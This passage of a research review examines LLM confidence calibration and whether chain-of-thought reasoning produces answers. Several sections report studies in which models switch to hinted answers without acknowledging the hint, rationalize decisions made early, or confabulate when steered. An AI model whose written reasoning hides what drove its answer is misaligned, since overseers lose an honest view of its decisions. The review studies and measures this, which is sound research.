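This suggests ordering a schema's fields as "reasoning", "answer", "confidence". If "confidence" comes before "answer", the model has to fill it in before reaching the position just after the answer. The harm may be slight when the reasoning already states the answer. It could be greater when "confidence" comes first and "answer" comes before any reasoning, because a model that does no separate thinking then has only the question to go on. Kumaran and colleagues did not compare field orders, so this advice is an inference from the mechanism.

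Asking a model for its confidence before it answers may also make the answer less accurate. Jang, Choi and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Confidence Triggers Self-Verification*, trained a 3-billion-parameter Llama model to state its confidence. Accuracy fell below the original model's when the request came straight after the question, but improved when it came after the answer. Finlay and colleagues' models also stated their confidence before reasoning, but they lost much less accuracy, scoring 0.9 and 1.6 points below models trained for accuracy alone. The loss may have been smaller because their training also rewarded correct answers.

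### Fact-and-Reflection prompting

Before models had thinking phases, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2024) tried to improve calibration with a template in *Fact-and-Reflection (FaR) Improves Confidence Calibration of Large Language Models*. The model lists relevant facts and their sources, reflects on them, and then answers. The idea came from the finding in psychology that people who start reasoning from the first fact they recall tend to become overconfident.

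Fact-and-Reflection prompting has the model list relevant facts and their sources, then reflect on them before answering. It lowered GPT-3's expected calibration error (ECE) from 0.303 to 0.228 on general-knowledge questions and yes/no questions that need some inference, such as whether Aristotle used a laptop. The reported reduction is 23.5%, although these two figures imply 24.8%. Both steps seem to matter, since listing facts and sources without reflecting on them gave an ECE of 0.295. The best competing prompt, which had the model answer a set of smaller questions first, reached 0.260.

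For these figures, Zhao and colleagues averaged the results of two methods of estimating confidence, one based on the probabilities of the answer's tokens and one on the probability that the model would call its answer true. They left out the model's stated confidence because it had performed worst in their first comparison.

Several other prompts, including "Let's think step by step", improved ECE a little but made the model more overconfident on individual questions. This can happen because ECE uses the average of each bin, where too much confidence in a wrong answer can cancel out too little confidence in a right one. Zhao and colleagues therefore also used a measure that scores right and wrong answers separately. On that measure, all seven comparison prompts did worse than simply asking the question, and only the full Fact-and-Reflection prompt did better. The researchers suggest that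 writing out steps makes the model too sure of the answer those steps lead to.

Fact-and-Reflection seems to work partly by making the model express doubt, for instance by adding that the evidence is insufficient. GPT-3 did this on 8.8% of questions, compared with 3.9% under the step-by-step prompt. Its accuracy was 25% on the questions where it expressed doubt and 67% on the rest. But an answer counted as correct only if it matched the expected one, so a reply that the question could not be answered was always marked wrong. Some of the gap may be due to that rule rather than to the model's ability to recognize hard questions.

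The method also lowered ECE in three open models with 13 billion parameters, for example from 0.194 to 0.111 in Vicuna. All of these models are now several generations old, and related prompts have had much less effect on models that reason before answering. *Reasoning about Uncertainty* (Mei, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tested four such models with a basic prompt for an answer and a confidence figure, a step-by-step version, and a version that asked for confidence at every step. Neither accuracy nor calibration depended much on the prompt.

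In a second request, Mei and colleagues gave a fresh copy of each model the earlier reasoning, told it to look for flaws and asked for a new confidence figure. This improved the calibration of o3-mini and DeepSeek R1, especially on hard factual questions. But it made Claude 3.7 Sonnet more overconfident, nearly doubling the share of answers it gave with 90% to 95% confidence. A neutral request to reconsider, with no mention of flaws, slightly increased the average expected calibration error across the three models.

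### Longer reasoning and confidence in wrong answers

A model that has checked a calculation should be more confident in the result, because it is more likely to be right. Calibration suffers when confidence rises without a matching rise in accuracy. Mei and colleagues found both patterns when they increased how much o3-mini and Claude 3.7 Sonnet reasoned. On graduate-level science questions, accuracy rose by 10.8% and expected calibration error (ECE) fell by 5.5%. On SimpleQA, a set of hard factual questions, accuracy hardly improved and ECE got worse. If a model never learned a fact, more reasoning cannot supply it, though it can produce more text in support of a guess.

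On questions that a model got wrong at every level of thinking, accuracy is zero, so the expected calibration error is the model's average confidence in its wrong answers. From the lowest level of thinking to the highest, this average rose by 7 points for o3-mini and 2 points for Claude.

In an example from *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning Models Is Not Effective for Knowledge-Intensive Tasks Yet* (2025), gpt-oss-20b first suggested that something had happened "maybe in 2005" and later wrote that it was "fairly sure", but the date was wrong. Similarly, the model judges in the previous section gave more concentrated scores after they wrote an explanation.

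Lacombe, Wu and Dilworth (2025), in *Don't Think Twice! Over-Reasoning Impairs Confidence Calibration*, report that longer thinking made Gemini 2.5 Flash more overconfident. The model had to guess how much confidence climate scientists had assigned to statements in official reports, rather than estimate how likely its own answer was to be right. With web search, its accuracy rose from 45.0% to 88.3%. This gain probably overstates how much evidence helps in general, because the reports print the confidence level beside each statement, where a search could find it.

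*Beware of Reasoning Overconfidence* (2025) reports a contrary result for tasks with several correct solutions, where models had to find as many as they could. With short chains of thought, models stayed confident as the tasks became harder and they missed more solutions, but with long chains their confidence fell along with their performance. Looking for more solutions may show a model that its list is incomplete, a cue that is absent when a question has only one answer.

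In *Calibration Drift Under Reasoning*, Hiremath and Hiremath (2026) argue that calibration first improves and then worsens as reasoning gets longer, but their evidence is weak. They tested Llama 3.1 8B on 47 trick questions, and its expected calibration error (ECE) fell from 0.104 with light reasoning to 0.050 with medium and 0.015 with heavy reasoning, so calibration kept improving. They also report that average confidence exceeded accuracy by more than 0.25 at every level. These results cannot both describe the same answers, because ECE is never smaller than the gap between average confidence and accuracy.

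The best-supported conclusion is that extra reasoning tends to improve calibration when it also improves accuracy, but can make a model more confident in its wrong answers when accuracy does not improve.

### Training a model to state its confidence

Training can reward accurate confidence directly. Guo, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Should Express Uncertainty Explicitly*, had a model state a confidence p after its answer and gave it a reward of 2p − p² if the answer was right and −p² if it was wrong. If the true chance of being right is q, the expected reward is

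q(2p − p²) − (1 − q)p² = 2pq − p²

The expected reward is highest when the model's stated confidence, p, equals its real chance of being right, q. The expected reward is then q², so the model also gains from answering more questions correctly.

On factual questions, this training reduced expected calibration error (ECE) from 0.383 to 0.049, while accuracy rose from 34.5% to 35.8%. The share of wrong answers with confidence above 0.7 fell from 88.6% to 3.9%.

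Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models*, tested an equivalent reward on Qwen3-8B and found that its effect is limited by the confidence values the model already uses. Before training, models almost always state one of a few high values, and fewer than 5% of responses give a confidence below 50%. Reinforcement learning can reward only outputs the model produces, so a model that rarely states 30% confidence has little chance to learn when 30% would be right.

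Their remedy is to first fine-tune the model on examples that cover the whole range of confidence levels evenly. The target confidence for each example is the average of the model's success rate on the question and the answer's score (1 if correct, 0 if wrong). If the model solves a problem 60% of the time, a correct answer gets a target of 0.8 and a wrong one gets 0.3. The table shows the effect on eight mathematics benchmarks, which are similar to the training problems, and eight general ones.

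| Training of Qwen3-8B | Mathematics: accuracy | Mathematics: ECE | General: accuracy | General: ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 59.3% | 0.344 | 45.4% | 0.469 |
| Reward for correct answers only | 64.2% | 0.315 | 43.9% | 0.515 |
| Reward for correct answers and accurate confidence | 65.3% | 0.145 | 44.0% | 0.312 |
| Fine-tuning first, then the same combined reward | 67.2% | 0.086 | 45.7% | 0.182 |

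In this experiment, rewarding the model only for correct answers slightly improved its expected calibration error (ECE) in mathematics, unlike in Finlay and colleagues' experiment, but worsened it on the general questions. Even the best method left an ECE of 0.182 on the general questions, so a model that is well calibrated on one kind of question may be poorly calibrated on another.

A simpler method needs no reinforcement learning. Jang and colleagues had a Llama model attempt each school mathematics problem ten times, then fine-tuned it to state the share of attempts that had succeeded. They trained it only on the confidence tokens, not on the reasoning or the answer. Expected calibration error fell from 0.207 to 0.057, and accuracy rose from 68.7% to 71.3%. The model also began to write longer responses, with more checking, when its confidence was low.

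Prompts usually reduce expected calibration error (ECE) less than training does. Fact-and-Reflection prompting cut ECE by about a quarter, and asking for confidence after the answer instead of before it cut ECE in mathematics by 16% for GPT-5.4 and 42% for Claude Sonnet 4.6. Training for confidence cut ECE by 58% to 87% on questions like those in the training set. The difference is large, though the comparison is rough because the studies used different models, questions and ways of measuring confidence.

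Guo and colleagues also trained a model to flag uncertain steps during its reasoning, so that software could look up missing facts before the model reached an answer. Using a classifier that read the model's internal state at each flag, the system sent 88.2% of wrong answers for a lookup, compared with 15.1% without the training. Accuracy rose from 17.7% to 28.5%, but this may not reflect better reasoning, because the untrained model properly marked its final answer in only 58.9% of responses, while the trained model almost always did. Among responses with a marked answer, accuracy seems to have been near 30% for both models.

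Users of commercial models generally cannot retrain them in this way, but they can record how often answers marked "95%" are right and adjust the figure to match. This corrects the calibration for similar questions but does not improve the ranking of answers by confidence. If the model marks every answer "95%", users still cannot tell from its confidence which answers to check.

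## Whether the written reasoning produces the answer

When a model's stated confidence does not show which answers to check, a user can read its reasoning instead. That helps only if the reasoning contributed to the answer. Reason-first output puts the answer last, but the model may have determined it before writing the first step. Diffusion models can visibly fill in the answer before the text above it. An autoregressive model's output would not show that the answer was determined early, so researchers have to test for it.

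### The paths from question to answer

Jia and colleagues describe a question as influencing the answer through the written reasoning, through a shortcut that bypasses it, or through both at once. The shortcut exists because the question is still in the model's input when it generates the answer.

Fu, Bao and colleagues (2025), in *Correlation or Causation*, use two edits to test what a model's answer depends on. They replace the reasoning with random reasoning, and they add a misleading opinion to the instructions, such as "I think the answer is" followed by a wrong answer. If an edit significantly lowers accuracy, they count the answer as depending on the part they edited. This gives four possible structures: the answer depends on the reasoning, the instructions, both or neither.

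| Structure | Random reasoning lowers accuracy | Misleading opinion lowers accuracy | Interpretation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Causal chain | Yes | No | The model reasons its way to the answer. |
| Common cause | No | Yes | The reasoning explains an answer reached by other means. |
| Full connection | Yes | Yes | The model does some of both. |
| Isolation | No | No | The model recalls the answer from the question alone. |

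Fu and colleagues regard a causal chain, in which the written reasoning produces the answer, as ideal. GPT-4 came close to this on three-digit multiplication, where replacing its reasoning with random reasoning cut its accuracy from 81.6% to 4.0%. On nine-digit addition, the same edit barely changed accuracy (99.8% and 99.4%), so GPT-4 evidently did not need the written steps there.

### Cutting the reasoning short and inserting mistakes

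Most tests of whether the written reasoning produces the answer go back to two papers from 2023. Turpin and colleagues added hints to the prompt, and Lanham and colleagues edited the reasoning.

Lanham and colleagues tested a 175-billion-parameter model on eight sets of multiple-choice questions. They cut off each chain of thought before the first sentence and after every sentence, and asked the model for an answer each time. They plotted the share of answers that matched the original answer against how much of the reasoning the model had seen. The area above this curve is zero if the answer never changes, and grows the longer the answer takes to settle.

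In a second test, the experimenters inserted a mistake into one sentence of the model's reasoning and let the model continue from there. In one question, 30% of a population own a television and 24% of those own at least four, so the correct answer is 7.2%. After the experimenters changed 24% to 20% in the reasoning, the model calculated 6%, which was not among the options, and chose 4.67%.

| Questions | Area, reasoning cut short | Area, mistake inserted | Accuracy without reasoning | Accuracy with reasoning |
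|---|---|---|---|---|
| AQuA (algebra) | 0.44 | 0.52 | 28% | 43% |
| LogiQA (logic) | 0.26 | 0.31 | 42% | 43% |
| MMLU (exam questions) | 0.12 | 0.21 | 68% | 71% |
| HellaSwag (text completion) | 0.12 | 0.23 | 71% | 66% |
| ARC Easy (school science) | 0.02 | 0.07 | 96% | 96% |

The reasoning changed more than 60% of the answers on AQuA, a set of algebra problems, but fewer than 10% on three sets of school science questions. The reasoning could influence an answer without improving it. On LogiQA, answers depended on the reasoning more than they did on any other set except AQuA, yet accuracy rose by only one point.

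Lanham and colleagues also replaced the reasoning with rows of dots, and the model was no more accurate than when it answered directly. Extra computation therefore did not explain why reasoning helped this model. Researchers still use these tests. *CASE* (2026), for example, replaces the whole chain of thought with an ellipsis, measures how often the answer changes, and treats more frequent changes as a sign of greater faithfulness.

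Deleting a model's written reasoning tests whether the model needs it, while falsifying the reasoning tests whether it can override what the model would otherwise say. The two tests can give opposite results. *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought* applied both to five small models on four kinds of yes/no question. Replacing the reasoning with an ellipsis changed at most 20% of the answers in 18 of the 20 combinations of model and task. But when the models had to spot anachronisms, reasoning edited to imply the wrong answer changed more than half of every model's answers. The models followed false steps even though they did not need written steps to answer these questions. Neither test directly shows what happens when a model writes its own steps and no one edits them.

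### Adding a hint and looking for it in the reasoning

Turpin and colleagues changed the prompt rather than the reasoning. According to *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026), they added features such as a pattern in the positions of the correct answers or a suggestion from a supposed authority. This influenced the models' answers, but the chains of thought did not mention the features.

In later versions of the test, the experimenter asks the model the same question with and without a hint. If the answer switches to the hinted option, the hint very probably caused the switch, and reasoning that does not mention the hint has left out something that affected the answer.

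*Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, a 2025 paper, reported that Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged such hints 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39% of the time. Young repeated the test with six kinds of hint on 12 open reasoning models. Acknowledgement rates ranged from 39.7% for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, so not all reasoning models have low rates.

A keyword search found acknowledgements in about 87.5% of the thinking text but only 28.6% of the visible answers, so a user who sees only the answers would miss most of them. All these rates depend on how researchers detect an acknowledgement. Young reports that three ways of classifying the same 10,276 responses gave overall rates that differed by up to 12.9 percentage points.

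### Whether an omission is unfaithful

In December 2025, Zaman and Srivastava objected in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* that the hint test confuses unfaithful reasoning with incomplete reasoning. A short text cannot list everything that influenced a large network, so it may describe part of the process accurately but leave out the hint.

The researchers first reproduced the usual result. In three small models, at least 80% of the answers that switched to the hinted option came with reasoning that did not mention the hint. They then replaced this reasoning with an ellipsis. In many settings this changed more than 20% of the answers, and in one it changed 60%. Some of the reasoning that did not mention the hint had therefore affected the answer.

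Next, they drew 128 responses to each question to see whether a model would mention the hint if it had more chances. If n of the responses switch to the hinted answer and c of those mention the hint, the probability that at least one of k responses mentions it is

1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k responses from n. When the hint was a professor's opinion, this probability reached nearly 90% for Gemma 3 4B with 16 responses, though it stayed below 50% for the other two models. It hardly rose when the hint was in the metadata or consisted of black squares beside the suggested option.

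Zaman and Srivastava take the rise as evidence that the reasoning was merely incomplete, but repeated sampling would produce it anyway. If a model mentions the hint in one response out of ten, at least one of 16 responses will mention it with probability 1 − 0.9¹⁶, or about 81%. Someone who reads a single response would find no mention of the hint nine times out of ten. The flat curves for the other hints could mean that mentions of them were very rare.

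Their analysis of causal paths is more convincing. Let x be the question without the hint and x_h the question with it, and let c and c_h be the reasoning that the model writes in each case. With p as the probability of the hinted answer, averaged over questions, they calculate

- direct effect = p(x_h, c) − p(x, c)
- indirect effect = p(x, c_h) − p(x, c)

Suppose, with invented figures, that a hint says the Paris clock will show 16:50. Without the hint, the model gives 16:50 a probability of 5%. Adding the hint but keeping the original reasoning raises this to 25%, a direct effect of 20 points. Leaving out the hint but inserting the reasoning the model wrote when given the hint raises the probability from 5% to 45%, an indirect effect of 40 points.

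When the hint was the professor's opinion, the indirect effect was clearly above zero for all three models on all three sets of questions. The hint changed the answer partly by changing the reasoning, so the reasoning was more than a justification for an answer the model had already settled on. The direct effect was generally larger for metadata hints, which state the answer outright.

This shows that the reasoning affects the answer, but not that it explains the decision well. A chain of thought that argues for 16:50 without mentioning the professor helps cause that answer but leaves out why the model began to argue for it. By Barez and colleagues' conditions, it is causally relevant but incomplete. Zaman and Srivastava claim only that reasoning isn't proved unfaithful by failing to mention a hint, not that all reasoning is faithful.

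The study's model for detecting mentions of the hint had a precision of 36% and a recall of 31%, so it missed most of the real mentions. The results of the ellipsis test still held for reasoning that contained none of the hint's words.

Tests can also rank models in opposite orders. Jia and colleagues compared two models on questions where a hint had changed the answer. Qwen3-8B acknowledged the hint in 89.4% of cases and DeepSeek-R1-Distill-14B in 54.3%. Another of their measures is how far the answer probabilities move when the model can no longer see its reasoning, and by that measure DeepSeek-R1-Distill-14B depended on its reasoning more. Jia and colleagues used acknowledgement as the standard, so they concluded that the other measure is unreliable. Zaman and Srivastava's objection applies to that standard too.

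### Decoding the answer before the reasoning begins

With an open model, researchers can look for an early decision in the activations, the numbers that the network computes at each token. They usually train a probe, a small classifier, to predict the model's later behaviour from these numbers.

*Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought* uses a very simple probe. At the last token before the reasoning, it takes the average activation for questions that the model went on to answer "yes" and subtracts the average for those it answered "no":

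w = mean activation before "yes" − mean activation before "no"

On new questions, the more closely the activation points in the direction of w, the more likely the model should be to answer "yes". The table shows how well this alignment predicted Gemma 2 9B's final answers, measured by AUROC, where 0.5 is chance.

| Task | Accuracy without reasoning | Accuracy with reasoning | AUROC before reasoning |
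|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting anachronisms | 87.4% | 87.8% | 0.999 |
| Judging social behaviour | 89.8% | 88.6% | 0.996 |
| Plausibility of sports statements | 77.8% | 89.0% | 0.956 |
| Logical deduction | 65.4% | 89.6% | 0.878 |

The probe predicted the answer best on tasks where reasoning helped least. On logical deduction, where reasoning raised this model's score by 24 points, the probe's AUROC ranged from 0.69 to 0.88 across the five models. On those questions, the model seems to do much of the computation while writing its reasoning.

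A model's final answer can be predictable before the model has settled on it. If a model usually gets a task right, any early sign of the right answer will also predict its final answer, even if the model goes on to work the answer out properly. Similarly, a person who guesses that 36 + 59 is about 95 can still get the final answer by doing the sum.

Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026), in *Therefore I am. I Think*, looked for early decisions in models that think before answering. Each request came with a list of tools, such as a weather service, and the model had to decide whether to call one. Probes predicted the decision before the first token of thinking, with an AUROC above 0.9 for both Qwen3-4B and GLM-Z1-9B on two benchmarks. The predictions got worse about 5% of the way through the thinking but were almost perfect by the end. The probes' predictions at the start and end agreed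 in over 80% of cases. In the rest, either the model changed its decision or the early probe was wrong.

Mirtaheri and Belkin (2026), in *Catching rationalization in the act*, used probes to predict motivated reasoning, in which a model switches to a hinted answer and then argues for it without mentioning the hint. In three open models with 4 to 8 billion parameters, the probes identified these cases before the models had written anything, with an AUROC of 0.65 to 0.82. That is well above chance, but it means the probes would misrank 18% to 35% of pairs made up of one motivated case and one other case.

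For comparison, GPT-5-nano read the whole response and judged whether the model would have given the same answer without the hint. The early probes did about as well as GPT-5-nano, and probes applied after the reasoning did better.

Mirtaheri and Belkin used another probe to recover the hinted option at different points in the reasoning. For Qwen3-8B on MMLU questions, the probe was right 99% of the time at the start, close to the chance level of 25% in the middle and 95% at the end. They suggest that the model returns to the hint as it prepares to answer. But they could also recover the hint when the model had rejected it, so being able to recover it does not show that the model used it.

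The hint that changed the most answers was a prewritten reply containing an answer, followed by a request to explain that answer. This is close to answer-first output, except that the experimenters chose the answer.

### Steering the answer

A probe finds a correlation. To test for a cause, researchers steer the model by adding the probe's direction to its activations while it writes:

new activation = old activation + α × w

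The number α sets the strength of the push, and its sign determines whether the push is towards "yes" or "no". *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought* compares this with an equally strong push in an unrelated direction. Steering along w changed more answers in every case. The share of answers changed by the unrelated push levelled off at around half, as one would expect if the model had begun to guess.

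In one example, steering led a model to write that Lionel Messi is a basketball player, which supported the wrong answer it had been pushed towards. The paper calls this confabulation. In other cases, which it calls non-entailment, the model wrote true premises and then a conclusion that did not follow from them. Because the answer had changed but the argument had not, steering must have affected the answer by some path other than the stated premises. Stronger steering more often produced both faults at once.

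Esakkiraja and colleagues steered decisions about tools. The table shows how many of 100 decisions changed at the strongest setting.

| Model and benchmark | Call suppressed | Call induced |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, When2Call | 49% | 62% |
| Qwen3-4B, BFCL | 26% | 53% |
| GLM-Z1-9B, When2Call | 11% | 21% |
| GLM-Z1-9B, BFCL | 58% | 79% |

The paper's abstract gives the range as 7% to 79%, depending on the model and benchmark. Steering with a direction taken from an unrelated true/false task changed no decisions.

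In one case, a user asked Qwen to play the song "Baby Shark" when the only available tool set the volume. Without steering, Qwen replied that it could not play music. With steering, its reasoning mentioned the same mismatch but concluded that the correct action was to set the volume to 100. On When2Call, two model judges classified 58 of Qwen's 62 induced calls the same way. They classified 53 as relying on invented facts, values or intentions, and the other five as acknowledging an obstacle but dismissing it on weak grounds.

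Suppressing a call more often led to long deliberation. When asked for a unisex salon in Pleasanton, Qwen normally searched immediately. Under steering, it wrote almost three times as much, including about whether the city needed a state after it, and finally asked the user for more details.

Both papers applied steering throughout the response, including the tokens of the answer or tool call, so it may have acted on the final choice directly, without changing any earlier decision. Part of the effect may also have come through the written reasoning. On When2Call, steering induced a call in 62% of cases when Qwen was thinking but in 29% when it was not. This difference suggests that the reasoning contributed to the effect, although a longer response also gives steering more tokens to act on.

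Steering shows that a model can produce reasons for a choice that the steering caused, but it does not show how often models do this without intervention. In the one reasoning model that *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought* tested, steering rarely changed the answer.

### When the written steps are needed

In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) tracked the answers of two large models, DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS 120B, during their reasoning. At each point, the researchers used a probe to predict the model's answer, made the model answer immediately, and asked a third model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, whether the text so far had indicated an answer.

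On MMLU questions, which mostly require recall, the probe and the forced answers matched the model's final answer well from the start, while Gemini could not identify it until later. On GPQA-Diamond, a harder subset of GPQA, all three methods started near chance and improved gradually. Boppana and colleagues compared how the probe's accuracy and Gemini's rose during the reasoning. For DeepSeek-R1, the difference was 0.417 on MMLU and 0.012 on GPQA-Diamond. For GPT-OSS, it was 0.435 and 0.227, so some gap remained on the harder questions.

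Reasoning is called performative when the model already strongly favours an answer but keeps writing as if it did not. For a question about the meaning of the term "New World Order", a probe predicted the final answer with over 90% confidence before DeepSeek-R1 began writing, yet the model went through all four options three times.

A confident early answer can still change. On another question, about what a line of code would print in Python 3, DeepSeek-R1 first favoured the Python 2 answer. After the model went through the options, the probe's confidence in that answer reached 90%. The model then took the version number into account, and both the text and the probe moved to the correct answer. Stopping the model at 90% would have produced the wrong answer.

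Expressions of doubt also partly reflected changes inside the model. In 215 of 522 responses to MMLU questions, the probe's confidence was at least 90% throughout. Steps in which the model reconsidered, backtracked or had a sudden realization were less than half as common in these responses as in the others. However, Boppana and colleagues found that the doubt appeared after the probe shifted in some settings and before it in others.

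Even on hard questions, the models wrote more than they needed. On GPQA-Diamond, stopping DeepSeek-R1 when its probe reached 80% confidence saved half the tokens and kept 97% of the original accuracy. On MMLU, stopping at 95% confidence saved 68% of the tokens and also kept 97% of the accuracy.

Difficulty depends on the model as well as the question. On the same MMLU questions, probes could decode the final answer earlier in larger models. Lanham and colleagues had also found that larger and more capable models usually relied less on their written reasoning, and that reasoning was less faithful on easier addition problems. Results from one model may therefore be a poor guide to its successor, which can answer more of the same questions without written reasoning.

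### The strength of the first answer

Written steps seldom change an answer that the model already strongly favoured, whether it is right or wrong, as *Unveiling Confirmation Bias in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* found. The paper estimates the strength of that first preference from the probabilities that the model gives each option when it answers directly. Its measure is the entropy of those probabilities, scaled to lie between 0 and 1:

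H = −(1 / log n) × Σᵢ pᵢ log pᵢ

Here n is the number of options. If a model gives four options probabilities of 97%, 1%, 1% and 1%, H is about 0.12. With 40%, 30%, 20% and 10%, it is about 0.92.

When Mistral-7B answered commonsense questions, low entropy was associated with shorter reasoning that had more words about the favoured option and fewer rejecting the others.

The paper used a vote among four stronger models to decide which option each chain of thought supported, and so where errors arose. When Mistral was confidently wrong, its reasoning tended to support the wrong option. When Mistral was unsure, it was more likely to give an answer that its reasoning did not support. A confident model may therefore follow its reasoning faithfully and gain nothing from it, because its first answer has already shaped that reasoning. These are correlations, mostly from one small model, but they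 agree with the indirect effect of hints that Zaman and Srivastava measured.

Written reasoning could improve accuracy more when the model was less able to answer directly. On algebra problems, OLMo2-7B answered 24.4% correctly without written steps and 52.8% with them.

### What reasoning training changes

Fu and colleagues compared five ordinary models with five reasoning models on six tasks each. They found the causal chain, in which the reasoning affects the answer and a misleading opinion does not, in 9 of 30 cases for the ordinary models and 19 of 30 for the reasoning models.

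The type of training seems to matter more than the presence of a thinking phase. Three of the reasoning models were trained to imitate the outputs of DeepSeek-R1, a method called distillation, and each showed the causal chain on three of the six tasks. QwQ-32B, which learned mainly through reinforcement learning with automatically checked answers, showed it on five. DeepSeek-R1, whose training combined both methods, also showed it on five. Imitation improved accuracy but not the causal structure. A distilled version of Qwen2.5-32B averaged 84% on the six tasks, compared with 76% for the ordinary instruction-trained version, but both showed the causal chain on three.

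The difference between three tasks and five is small, and the classification depends on significance tests, which can miss weak effects. Random reasoning is also an extreme edit. When Fu and colleagues replaced DeepSeek-R1's visible reasoning on nine-digit additions but left its original thinking unchanged, accuracy fell from 99.6% to 27.8%. When they replaced the thinking instead, accuracy was 99.4%. They count the first result as evidence that the reasoning causes the answer. It could also mean the model copies its answer from the nearest text, even when its own earlier thinking supports a different one.

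## Whether a prescribed structure makes the reasoning more faithful

If a model can ignore its written reasoning, a developer might require a checklist, a rubric or a trace to make the answer depend more on that reasoning. Part of the appeal is that people could then control the answer by editing the reasoning. For example, a teacher who disagrees with one item in a model's rubric could change it and expect the grade to change accordingly. *Breaking the Chain* (Somov, Chaichuk et al., 2026) tested whether the grade does change in this way.

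The researchers chose tasks in which a fixed rule turns the intermediate structure into the decision, so each edit to the structure has exactly one correct result. In one task, a model grades a chemistry answer by marking each item of a rubric true or false, and the score is the number of items marked true. The researchers changed the marked rubric, put it back into the response as if the model had written it, and let the model write only the score. The model could still see the question and the student's answer.

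The table shows how Qwen3-8B graded two answers about why silicon's fifth electron is so much harder to remove than its fourth.

| Student and rubric | Items marked true | Score the model gave |
|---|---|---|
| First student, model's own rubric | 7 | 7 |
| First student, one item flipped to false | 6 | 6 |
| Second student, model's own rubric | 4 | 6 |
| Second student, rubric corrected by the researchers | 2 | 2 |

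The model followed both edits. If it had taken the first student's score directly from the student's answer, it would have kept the 7. However, the paper treats the second student's original score of 6 as matching the rubric, but only four items are marked true, so the model either miscounted or got the score from somewhere else.

### Consistency before and after an edit

Write m for the structure, C(m) for the decision it implies and y for the model's decision, with m\* and y\* for the versions after an edit. Somov and colleagues use two main measures:

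- Self-consistency is the share of cases in which y = C(m).
- Strong faithfulness is the share of cases in which y = C(m) and also y\* = C(m\*).

The gap between them is the share of cases in which the model was consistent before the edit but not after it. The table gives averages across 12 open models with 1.7 to 235 billion parameters, all run without thinking.

| Task | Structure | Consistent before edit | Consistent after edit | Consistent both times | Gap in points |
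|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grading chemistry answers | Rubric | 63% | 58% | 46% | 18 |
| Checking claims | Answers to yes/no questions | 70% | 55% | 46% | 24 |
| Checking statements about a table | Database-style query | 29% | 48% | 22% | 7 |
| Predicting what code returns | Trace of the variables | 46% | 30% | 23% | 24 |

In the paper's text, the gap is about 18 to 23 points on three of the tasks, which matches the results when the largest model is excluded.

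Random errors can produce a gap even when a model takes the edit into account. Suppose a model always bases its score on the rubric but miscounts at random one time in five. It would be consistent in 80% of cases before the edit but in only 64% (0.8 × 0.8) both before and after it, a gap of 16 points. Such errors could explain much of the gap in grading, because consistency hardly fell after the edit, and for Llama 3.1 70B it rose from 70% to 77%.

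The code task provides much better evidence that models bypass the structure. Qwen3-235B's answers matched its own traces 74% of the time but the edited traces only 17%. Random errors would not produce such a large drop. The code was still in the prompt, so the model could presumably work out the result from that.

A structure can also improve accuracy without the answer being based on it. When models wrote a query before judging a statement about a table, average accuracy rose from 41% to 49% (or 47% for the 11 models tested both ways). Yet their verdicts matched the results of their own queries in only 29% of cases. A working query would match a true/false verdict half the time by chance, so many of the queries probably could not run. Writing them still seems to have helped some models. On claims, where models did well without a structure, the checklist lowered accuracy from 82% to 59%.

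### Whether a model should follow a false edit

A model that keeps its answer after an edit to its reasoning trace may be right to do so. In one of the paper's examples, a function adds 1 to its input and doubles the result, so f(3) returns 8. The researchers change the trace from y = 4 to y = 7 and count 14 as the consistent answer. A model that reads the code and answers 8 fails the test but answers the user's question correctly.

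The design partly answers this objection, because the researchers also corrected structures that the model had got wrong. Most models followed false edits more often than corrections, especially in grading and on tables. If they resisted edits only when the edits were false, they would have followed corrections more often. However, the corrections all come from cases in which the model had made a mistake, and these are probably harder than the cases with false edits.

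Somov and colleagues also told the models that someone might have altered the structure and that it took priority over the rest of the prompt. In a stronger version, they called the structure the ultimate truth. If models had kept their answers because they treated the edits as errors, these instructions should have raised faithfulness. With the stronger version, average strong faithfulness rose only from 46% to 48% in grading and from 46% to 51% on claims. But on claims it rose from 50% to 76% for Qwen3-32B and from 59% to 75% for Llama 3.1 70B, so these two models may well have been treating the edits as errors. On code, Qwen3-235B stayed near 15%.

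The instructions sometimes made results worse. Qwen3-8B improved from 52% to 63% in grading but fell from 31% to 21% on claims, where its accuracy also fell from 63% to 39%. Qwen3-235B's accuracy on claims fell from 40% to zero, which suggests it stopped giving usable verdicts, since the choice was between "supported" and "refuted".

A test described in *EDIT* (2026) largely avoids the problem of false edits. It changes the mark scheme and checks whether the grader's score changes by the right amount. A mark scheme is a rule that the teacher sets, so a model has no factual grounds for rejecting a new one. *EDIT* counts zeros separately because a grader can appear faithful by giving zero every time.

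Sun and colleagues' causal graphs did better under substitution, perhaps because checking the claim in a separate turn made it clearer that the graph was meant to decide the answer.

### Asking for faithful reasoning

The instructions above concern a structure that someone else has edited. A user might instead ask the model to make its own reasoning faithful.

Basu and Chakraborty (2026), in *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity*, tested whether DeepSeek-V3.2 depends more on its reasoning steps when asked to explain why each one is necessary. They had the model classify 100 film reviews as positive or negative, then removed one sentence of its reasoning at a time to measure step necessity, the share of sentences whose removal changed the answer. Asking for the explanations raised the average number of steps from 12.3 to 17.6, but step necessity rose only from 14.1% to 15.4%.

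Another prompt, which asked for the signs of sentiment one by one, raised step necessity from 11.9% to 20.6%, but accuracy fell from 95% to 76%. The task had a larger effect than either prompt. Necessity was 8% on artificial reviews with a single cue and 28% on reviews with conflicting cues, such as terrible acting and a beautiful story.

Low step necessity is weaker evidence of unfaithfulness than the paper suggests. If two sentences each support the answer, the model can still reach it when either one is removed. Basu and Chakraborty reply that GPT-5.4's necessity of 0.1% would imply at least 1,000 independent routes to the answer, which they consider absurd. But their inequality gives at most 1,000 routes, and two would be enough to make every step dispensable.

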